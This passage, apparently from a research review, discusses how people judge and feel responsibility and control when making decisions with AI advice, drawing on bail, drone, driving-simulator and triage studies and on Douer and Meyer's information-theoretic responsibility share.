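Observers judge responsibility from a description of what someone did, without knowing how it felt to make the decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, showed Americans cases based on real bail decisions in Florida. Courts there used COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending or failing to appear in court. In one experiment (200 respondents), a human judge followed advice from an AI or another human. In the other (194 respondents), an AI or a human judge made the decision.

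Lima and colleagues distinguish eight notions of responsibility, so respondents rated several statements about the adviser or decision-maker. The right-hand column of the table has untested versions of these statements for the doctor whose older patient died on the ward.

| Notion | What it means in the bail study | A statement for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Should ensure that the defendant's rights are protected | "I should have made sure that both patients got proper care." |
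| Task | Has the job of protecting those rights | "It was my job to allocate the bed." |
| Authority | Is in charge of the matter | "I was in charge of the decision." |
| Power | Has the necessary skills | "I had the skills to make this decision well." |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | "I should explain my decision to the family." |
| Cause | Brought about the result by the decision | "My decision contributed to the patient's death." |
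| Blame or praise | Deserves blame or praise for the result | "I deserve blame for the patient's death." |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | "I should compensate the family." |

Respondents agreed most strongly that advisers and decision-makers, human or not, should justify themselves. They also tended to agree with the statements about obligation, task, authority and power. They agreed least with those about blame and liability. Ratings of cause and praise were close to neutral.

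The ratings also formed two groups. People who gave a high rating for obligation tended to do the same for task, authority and power. Cause, blame, praise and liability formed the second group, while answerability belonged to neither. Respondents attributed more of the first group to humans than to AI, but they rated humans and AI about the same for cause, blame and liability. A study that asked only about blame would therefore have missed the clear difference in ratings for tasks.

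The experiment with advisers shows that the public is willing to blame software, and *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, found the same willingness. Respondents in that study also held a human-robot team about as responsible as a team of two humans. The experiment with advisers did not measure how responsible the judge was for following the advice, so it does not show whether AI advice reduces the blame on the person who decides.

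*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, comes closer to the operator's position. It reports two online experiments with 780 people in total. In the scenario, an AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

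The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. In one version the nurse had to authorise each decision, in another the nurse intervened only when necessary, and in the third the system ran without human control. Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two versions, although lawyers and regulators pay much attention to whether a person approves every decision or only supervises. Ratings in the third version differed greatly from both, by at least 1.39 standard deviations, presumably because people held the nurse less responsible when the nurse had no part in the decision.

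The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When the system did not meet them, respondents held the IT staff and the board more responsible. This effect explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, after allowing for the nurse's role. Researchers usually call effects of this size small, though the abstract calls this one pronounced. The system always met or failed both conditions together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

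Respondents blamed managers and designers more when the system was badly designed, but their rating of the nurse who had to work with it did not change significantly. Operators may see this differently. The drone overseers felt far less responsible when the system gave them only one action, even though they formally supervised it. A nurse with a confirm button and no real alternative might also feel less responsible, yet face as much public blame as a colleague with a well-designed system. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different cases and nobody asked operators and observers about the same decision.

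Observers also differ in how strictly they judge. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* measured people's own sense of agency through both intentional binding and direct ratings. Those with a stronger sense of agency judged others more strictly for accidental harm. When senior doctors review a junior colleague's decision, their verdict may partly depend on how much control they themselves usually feel.

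### What "I was responsible" can mean

A single rating of responsibility is difficult to interpret because "responsible" can refer to any of the eight notions. Suppose the doctor followed the software's recommendation, and the older patient died on the ward. On a scale from 1 to 7, she might give 6 for contributing to the death, 7 for having a duty to care for the patient, 2 for deserving blame and 1 for owing compensation. If a researcher asks her only to rate "I was responsible for the patient's death", she could reasonably give any of these numbers, or something in between.

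The ambiguity can also distort a comparison between designs. Suppose the software now decides every case, and another patient dies. The doctor's rating for cause falls from 6 to 1, because she did nothing, while her ratings for duty, blame and liability stay the same. Her experience is the same however she interprets "responsible", but her interpretation changes the researcher's conclusion. If she takes the word to mean that she caused the death, her answer drops by five points, and the researcher concludes that the new design has destroyed her sense of responsibility. If she takes it to mean duty, her answer stays the same, and the researcher concludes that the design is harmless.

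In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues label their main item "moral responsibility", but the statement does not contain the word "moral". People with one action also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash, so their lower responsibility ratings may partly reflect a sensible judgment about causation. The team also collected answers on blame and punishment, which would better test whether people felt less at fault.

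The same problem weakens the team's conclusion that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. Participants agreed to some extent that the system was responsible for the crash, but people also say a faulty brake was responsible for an accident without thinking the brake did anything wrong.

The studies also asked about responsibility for different things. The drone overseers rated their responsibility for a crash, the Belgian cadets for their own decisions, and the Dutch health professionals for patients' well-being. A doctor can feel entirely responsible for choosing the younger patient over the older one but hardly responsible for the older patient's death, which she attributes to sepsis and a shortage of beds. If responsibility ratings drop less in one study than in another, the difference may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than the AI.

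Separate statements avoid much of this confusion. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ask observers separately about causality, blame and foreseeability. The pattern in the bail study suggests that three statements, about duty, blame and having to explain the decision, might cover most of an operator's sense of responsibility. However, the bail ratings came from observers, and someone who took part in the decision might distinguish cause from blame more clearly. A doctor may be certain both that her choice contributed to a death and that she did nothing wrong. A study of operators should therefore include a fourth statement about cause, at least until researchers know whether operators' ratings of cause and blame go together.

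Each statement should also name the decision or outcome it refers to, and researchers should check how people understand the statement. Lima and colleagues interviewed six people while they completed a draft of the survey, then reworded several statements that respondents had misunderstood.

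## Does feeling in control match having control?

Feeling in control matches having control only loosely. In simple laboratory tasks, people who contribute more to a decision say they contributed more, at least on average. In a driving simulator, researchers did not find most of the links they expected between drivers' ratings and their behaviour, and one link ran in the opposite direction. No study yet seems to compare clinicians' ratings of control with their measured influence on real allocation decisions.

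People can rate their control highly even when they have little influence over a decision, because advice can affect their judgment before they notice it. Suppose the doctor with one free bed opens the software before she has formed a view. It recommends the younger patient, so she looks through the files for signs that he will do better, finds some and gives him the bed. She weighed reasons and nobody stopped her, so she can honestly report full control. If the software had recommended the older patient, she might have found reasons for that choice instead. *Do as AI say* suggests that physicians who accepted wrong diagnostic advice did so for a similar reason, because the advice directed their attention to features that fitted it. A doctor who always agrees with the software also never finds out whether her override works, so her rating depends partly on her assumption that it does.

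When the system is poor, people can have more control than they feel they have. A doctor who has to correct the software in every second case has a lot of influence, but she may remember the work as a struggle and rate her control as low.

### A car that steers towards a motorcyclist

The most direct test so far is a driving simulator experiment reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). On a simulated country road, 24 people from the student and research community in Delft controlled only the steering, while the car kept to 50 km/h. They had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming ones.

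The automation steered along a pre-recorded path. In every automated run, this path at some point led into a motorcyclist without warning, as if the system had failed to detect the rider, and only the driver could prevent the crash. The team had told participants that the system was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

Each participant drove once without automation and then four times in each of two modes, in random order. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, so the driver felt the automation's steering as a force and could push against it. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually resumed once the driver had not pushed for more than a second.

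After each run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of the statements follow the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for designers.

| Property | What drivers rated |
|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | Nothing, because the domain was the same in both modes |
| Compatible representations | The car understood my intentions; I understood its behaviour; we were working towards the same goal |
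| Ability and authority | I had sufficient control over the car |
| Explicit links | I felt responsible for the driving task |

The other two statements were about safety and trust. George and colleagues kept the list short because people had to answer it after every run, and they acknowledge that this leaves gaps. For example, the statement on responsibility covers whether drivers are aware of their responsibility, but not whether an investigator could trace the car's actions to them.

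Meanwhile, the simulator recorded what drivers did. Reaction time ran from the start of the dangerous manoeuvre to the driver's first detectable response. Conflict was how strongly the driver and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. The team also measured the greatest force the driver applied to the wheel, the number of takeovers, the shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist, how smoothly the car moved, how often the driver reversed the steering, and how far the car strayed from the automation's path.

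### Where the ratings and the behaviour parted

Drivers' ratings and behaviour mostly agreed when the two modes were compared. In shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed less force, took over more often and left more time before a possible collision. They also seemed to feel more in control, understand the car better and trust it more. The team treats these differences in ratings as exploratory because it had not predicted them and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

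Agreement was much weaker in the analysis of individual runs. The team had predicted 15 links between a rating and a type of behaviour, and tested them with a model that accounted for the mode and for how high each driver tended to rate. One prediction held, which was that drivers felt the car understood them less the more they and the automation pushed against each other. Thirteen of the links were not significant, though with only 24 drivers the study could easily have missed some.

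In the last result, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control (p = 0.014), the opposite of what the team expected. A strict correction for 15 tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.003. The result on conflict would still be significant (p = 0.001), but this one would not, so it needs replication.

George and colleagues consider two explanations. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and reacted late, or drivers who reacted late may have had to make a larger correction, which gave them a stronger sense of having done something. The team doubts the first because shared control had both faster reactions and higher control ratings. But the model already adjusted for mode, so complacency could still explain differences between runs in the same mode. Whatever the cause, anyone who judged these runs by control ratings alone would have tended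 to prefer those in which the driver was slower to avoid the motorcyclist.

In an exploratory analysis, drivers gave lower control ratings in runs where the car strayed further from the automation's path. This distance is a rough measure of the driver's own influence on the car's course, and it showed no relation to responsibility ratings. Some drivers' written comments suggest why the control ratings fell. They said it felt as if the system was taking control away when the wheel pushed against their intention. Drivers may have determined more of the car's course in those runs but enjoyed the driving less.

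The one confirmed link also raises a problem, because the car could not understand anybody. It followed a fixed path and did not adapt to the driver. Low resistance at the wheel was enough to make people feel understood. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to produce this feeling by careful tuning alone. If so, a high rating is poor evidence for compatible representations.

Responsibility ratings were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly. The team had clearly told participants that they were responsible, and participants seem to have accepted this even though the system sometimes made the job harder. In the comments, one driver felt less responsible when the wheel forced a move, and another when there was nothing to do in traded control. The comments are only a rough guide, since two coders working independently agreed on just 38 of the 57 factors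 in them. Cohen's kappa was −0.20 because the coders never both marked a factor as absent. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

### From the steering wheel to the recommendation

The simulator study's method applies to AI advice better than its results do. Researchers can plant a wrong recommendation, the counterpart of the silent failure, then record what the doctor does and ask for ratings straight after the case. They should also include cases without an error, because every automated run in the simulator contained a failure and participants may have learned to wait for it.

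The link between low resistance and feeling understood might also hold for medical decision software, though nobody has tested this. If the software's recommendations usually match a doctor's own judgment, she would meet little resistance and might conclude that it shares her priorities when it has only been used on easy cases.

Other parts of the experiment have no close equivalent in the doctor's decision. A driver can see the motorcyclist, but the doctor cannot see that a survival estimate is wrong. George and colleagues also deliberately made the human better than the automation at that moment, and they leave the opposite situation to future research. Drivers push on the wheel continuously, whereas the doctor makes one choice per case. The time she takes is ambiguous, because she may agree quickly by reflex or because the case is clear. Researchers who study advice therefore need a measure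 of influence that they can calculate from the decisions alone.

### How much does the advice leave open?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose such a measure. It compares how uncertain a decision is before and after someone learns what the system recommended. If the recommendation removes all the uncertainty, the person added nothing of their own. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy, from information theory:

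H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Z is the decision, and p(z) is how often each option occurs. For two equally frequent options, H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The person's share is then:

Share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the system's output, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the decision once Y is known. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the decision and 1 if the two are independent. Douer and Meyer's general formula covers everything the automation does, from collecting information to selecting an action. This shorter version applies when the system gives a classification or recommendation and the person makes the final decision.

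Suppose the doctor makes 200 choices between a younger and an older patient. The software recommends each equally often, and she follows it 90 per cent of the time, whichever patient it favours. She therefore chooses each equally often too, and H(Z) is 1. Once we know the recommendation, only a 10 per cent chance of a different choice remains:

H(Z|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

Her share is 0.47. The table shows how it changes with the rate at which she follows the advice.

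| Advice followed | Decisions against the advice, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 50 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who rejects one recommendation in ten has almost half of the maximum share, and one who rejects one in a hundred has about a twelfth, so the share is not a percentage of decisions.

### When agreement looks like deference

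Two doctors each agree with the software in 99 of 100 cases. One reads both files and writes down her choice before she opens the recommendation. The other opens the recommendation and clicks "accept". Both have a share of 0.08. If the software broke down, the first would make the same decisions as before, but we don't know what the second would do.

Under Douer and Meyer's definition, both doctors should get a low share, because it measures the person's unique contribution and neither doctor added much that the software would not have produced alone. But if the share were used to measure control, a skilled doctor with good software would appear to have almost none. Researchers can tell the two doctors apart by recording each doctor's choice before she sees the advice, or by deliberately giving wrong advice in a few cases.

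A high share does not prove good judgement either. A doctor who ignored the files and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who always did the opposite of the software's recommendation would score 0, because the recommendation would still determine every decision. The share is also an average over many cases and assumes that people's behaviour stays stable, so it cannot show how far the doctor determined the decision about a particular patient. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, describes its analysis as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

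Other researchers try to separate the two kinds of agreement statistically. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) used a computational model to estimate how far people in an air traffic control task treated an aid as an adviser and how far it triggered their responses more directly. Compared with working without the aid, people were more accurate when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

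### Comparing people's contribution with their own estimate of it

Two laboratory experiments compared the share with people's own ratings. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked students in Tel Aviv to act as quality inspectors. A rectangle appeared on the screen, and they had to decide whether it came from a group of mostly longer rectangles (defective items) or mostly shorter ones (intact items). A red or green light showed how a classification system had labeled the same item. After every decision, participants saw whether they had been right.

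The first experiment had 60 participants. Half did an easier version of the task, in which the two groups of rectangles overlapped less. Each participant made 100 decisions with a weaker system, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and 100 with a stronger one, which classified 87 per cent correctly. In the second experiment, 30 people did the harder version with two strong systems. One was over-cautious and showed red for about 80 per cent of items, although only 40 per cent were defective.

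Douer and Meyer calculated three values for each combination. The theoretical share is what a perfectly rational person would have. The measured share comes from the participants' decisions. The rating averages participants' scores, from 1 to 7, on three statements about how much they had relied on the system and how much it had contributed. A higher rating means a larger contribution by the person.

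| Participant's task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weaker | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Harder | Stronger | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weaker | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Easier | Stronger | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Harder (second experiment) | Stronger | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Harder (second experiment) | Stronger, over-cautious | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

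The ratings followed the measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94 across six group averages. This is the best evidence that people can judge their own influence, but because it compares groups, it does not show that the individuals who rated their contribution highest had contributed most.

Douer and Meyer also examined what explained the ratings. People's actual contribution accounted for part of the difference between conditions, but their opinion of the system accounted for more, especially in the second experiment. Participants seem to have reasoned that a good system left them little to add. This reasoning works if they judge the system correctly, and they had feedback on every decision to help them do so. The doctor rarely learns whether a recommendation was right, since nobody can observe how the older patient would have done if he had been given the bed. If her impression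 of the software is wrong, her sense of her own contribution may be wrong too.

The experiments also show that more human influence can lead to worse decisions. Participants with the harder task and the stronger system kept a much larger share of the influence than they should have. Together with the system, they distinguished the items less well than the system did alone, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability. A hospital that tried to maximize its doctors' influence could end up with worse allocations.

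The three statements are about contribution, not about feeling in control or morally responsible. Participants also rated the statement that a human aided by this system remains responsible for the classification process. Those with the harder task gave it an average of 4.3 for the stronger system, but rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The team treats the responsibility rating as a judgement about another person, and the two scales are not strictly comparable. But the gap is what one would expect if people can think they contributed little and still hold the human responsible.

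### Who catches the wrong advice?

Researchers can measure control more directly by planting errors in the AI's advice. The override rate alone is not enough, because it does not separate good rejections from bad ones. Suppose a doctor works through 40 simulated cases, and the advice is wrong in ten. She rejects six of the ten wrong recommendations and three of the 30 right ones. Her override rate is 9 out of 40, her error-detection rate is 60 per cent, and she wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good advice. A colleague who rejects nine recommendations at random has the same override rate but would catch only about two of the errors on average.

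Error detection tests what Van den Bosch and colleagues call normative control more strictly than compliance alone does, but researchers still usually need a guideline or an expert to determine which advice is wrong.

Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, applied this idea to allocation. To study whether keeping a human in the loop is enough to ensure unbiased decisions, they built a simulated pandemic in which a participant and an AI triage patients together. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, the thesis in which people did not resist unexplained biased advice, assigned participants to either a biased or an unbiased AI. Comparing the decisions of two such groups shows the AI's influence without asking participants about it. If people with the unbiased AI gave older patients a bed in 40 per cent of cases and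 similar people with the biased AI did so in 25 per cent, the bias would account for the 15-point difference, even if every participant reported full control.

*Just Following AI Orders* found that biased AI recommendations led respondents to choose the police more often when the emergency involved African-American or Muslim men, although each respondent still made the final decision.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports that laypeople judging how urgently someone needed care often ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. In *Do as AI say*, by contrast, physicians tended to agree with the advice they received, especially those with less expertise in the task. The difference may be due to the task, the source of the advice or the people, so a hospital cannot assume that its own doctors will catch errors just because people in another study did.

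Few studies compare ratings of control with error detection. Laxar and colleagues came close, but they measured trust instead of control. Trust was higher when the AI gave explanations, although the AI's influence on decisions was not. In the firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues measured both experienced control and appropriate interventions, but their combined control score cannot show whether participants' feeling of control matched their behaviour.

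A better comparison would collect a control rating after every case and identify those in which a doctor accepts planted wrong advice but reports full control. When Van der Waa and colleagues described the advice design, they warned that inaccurate advice could bias people without their knowledge. The health professionals in their study later felt most in control under that design. If doctors often reported full control after accepting wrong advice, a hospital could not rely on them to report when they needed help.

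### Why ask about the feeling at all?

Although ratings are an uncertain guide to influence, the main argument for collecting them instead of only counting overrides is that the feeling of control may affect what people do next. Douer and Meyer argue that operators who feel, correctly, that they make no difference may become less motivated to act when they should. For example, a doctor who has come to regard her click as a formality may stop reading the files. She would then fail to override the software when it made a serious mistake, even though she still could. On this view, a low rating is an early warning that override counts alone would not provide, because a hospital with good software might have few overrides anyway.

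The argument is plausible but has little direct support. Douer and Meyer base it on earlier research and did not measure motivation. They also mention the opposite reaction, in which operators interfere more than necessary to feel involved. In the driving study, drivers with higher control ratings reacted later. If complacency explains this, a stronger feeling of control could make people less watchful. Both very low and very high felt control might be harmful.

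An experiment could test this by changing how much control people feel they have while keeping their authority, time and advice the same. For example, researchers could tell one group of doctors, truthfully, how often earlier participants' overrides had led to a better allocation, and tell the other group nothing. They would then include some wrong advice in what both groups receive. If the informed group felt more in control and caught more errors without rejecting more good advice, the result would support the motivational argument.

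Until then, a designer who tries to raise the ratings directly risks making them less accurate. Smoother interaction made drivers feel understood by a car that could not understand them, and the drone overseers with several useless options felt more responsible for a crash they could not prevent. Douer and Meyer suggest continuously showing operators how well they and the system perform, and how much they themselves contribute, so that they can base their sense of control on accurate information. In a hospital, this could be a monthly summary of how often each doctor departed from the system's advice and what an expert panel later thought of those decisions.

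Ratings also reveal a burden that behaviour cannot. Douer and Meyer warn that operators may blame themselves, or face legal liability, for outcomes to which they contributed very little. For example, a doctor with a share of 0.08 might feel entirely responsible for every patient refused a bed. The hospital could see her small share in her decision records, but it would have to ask her how responsible she feels.
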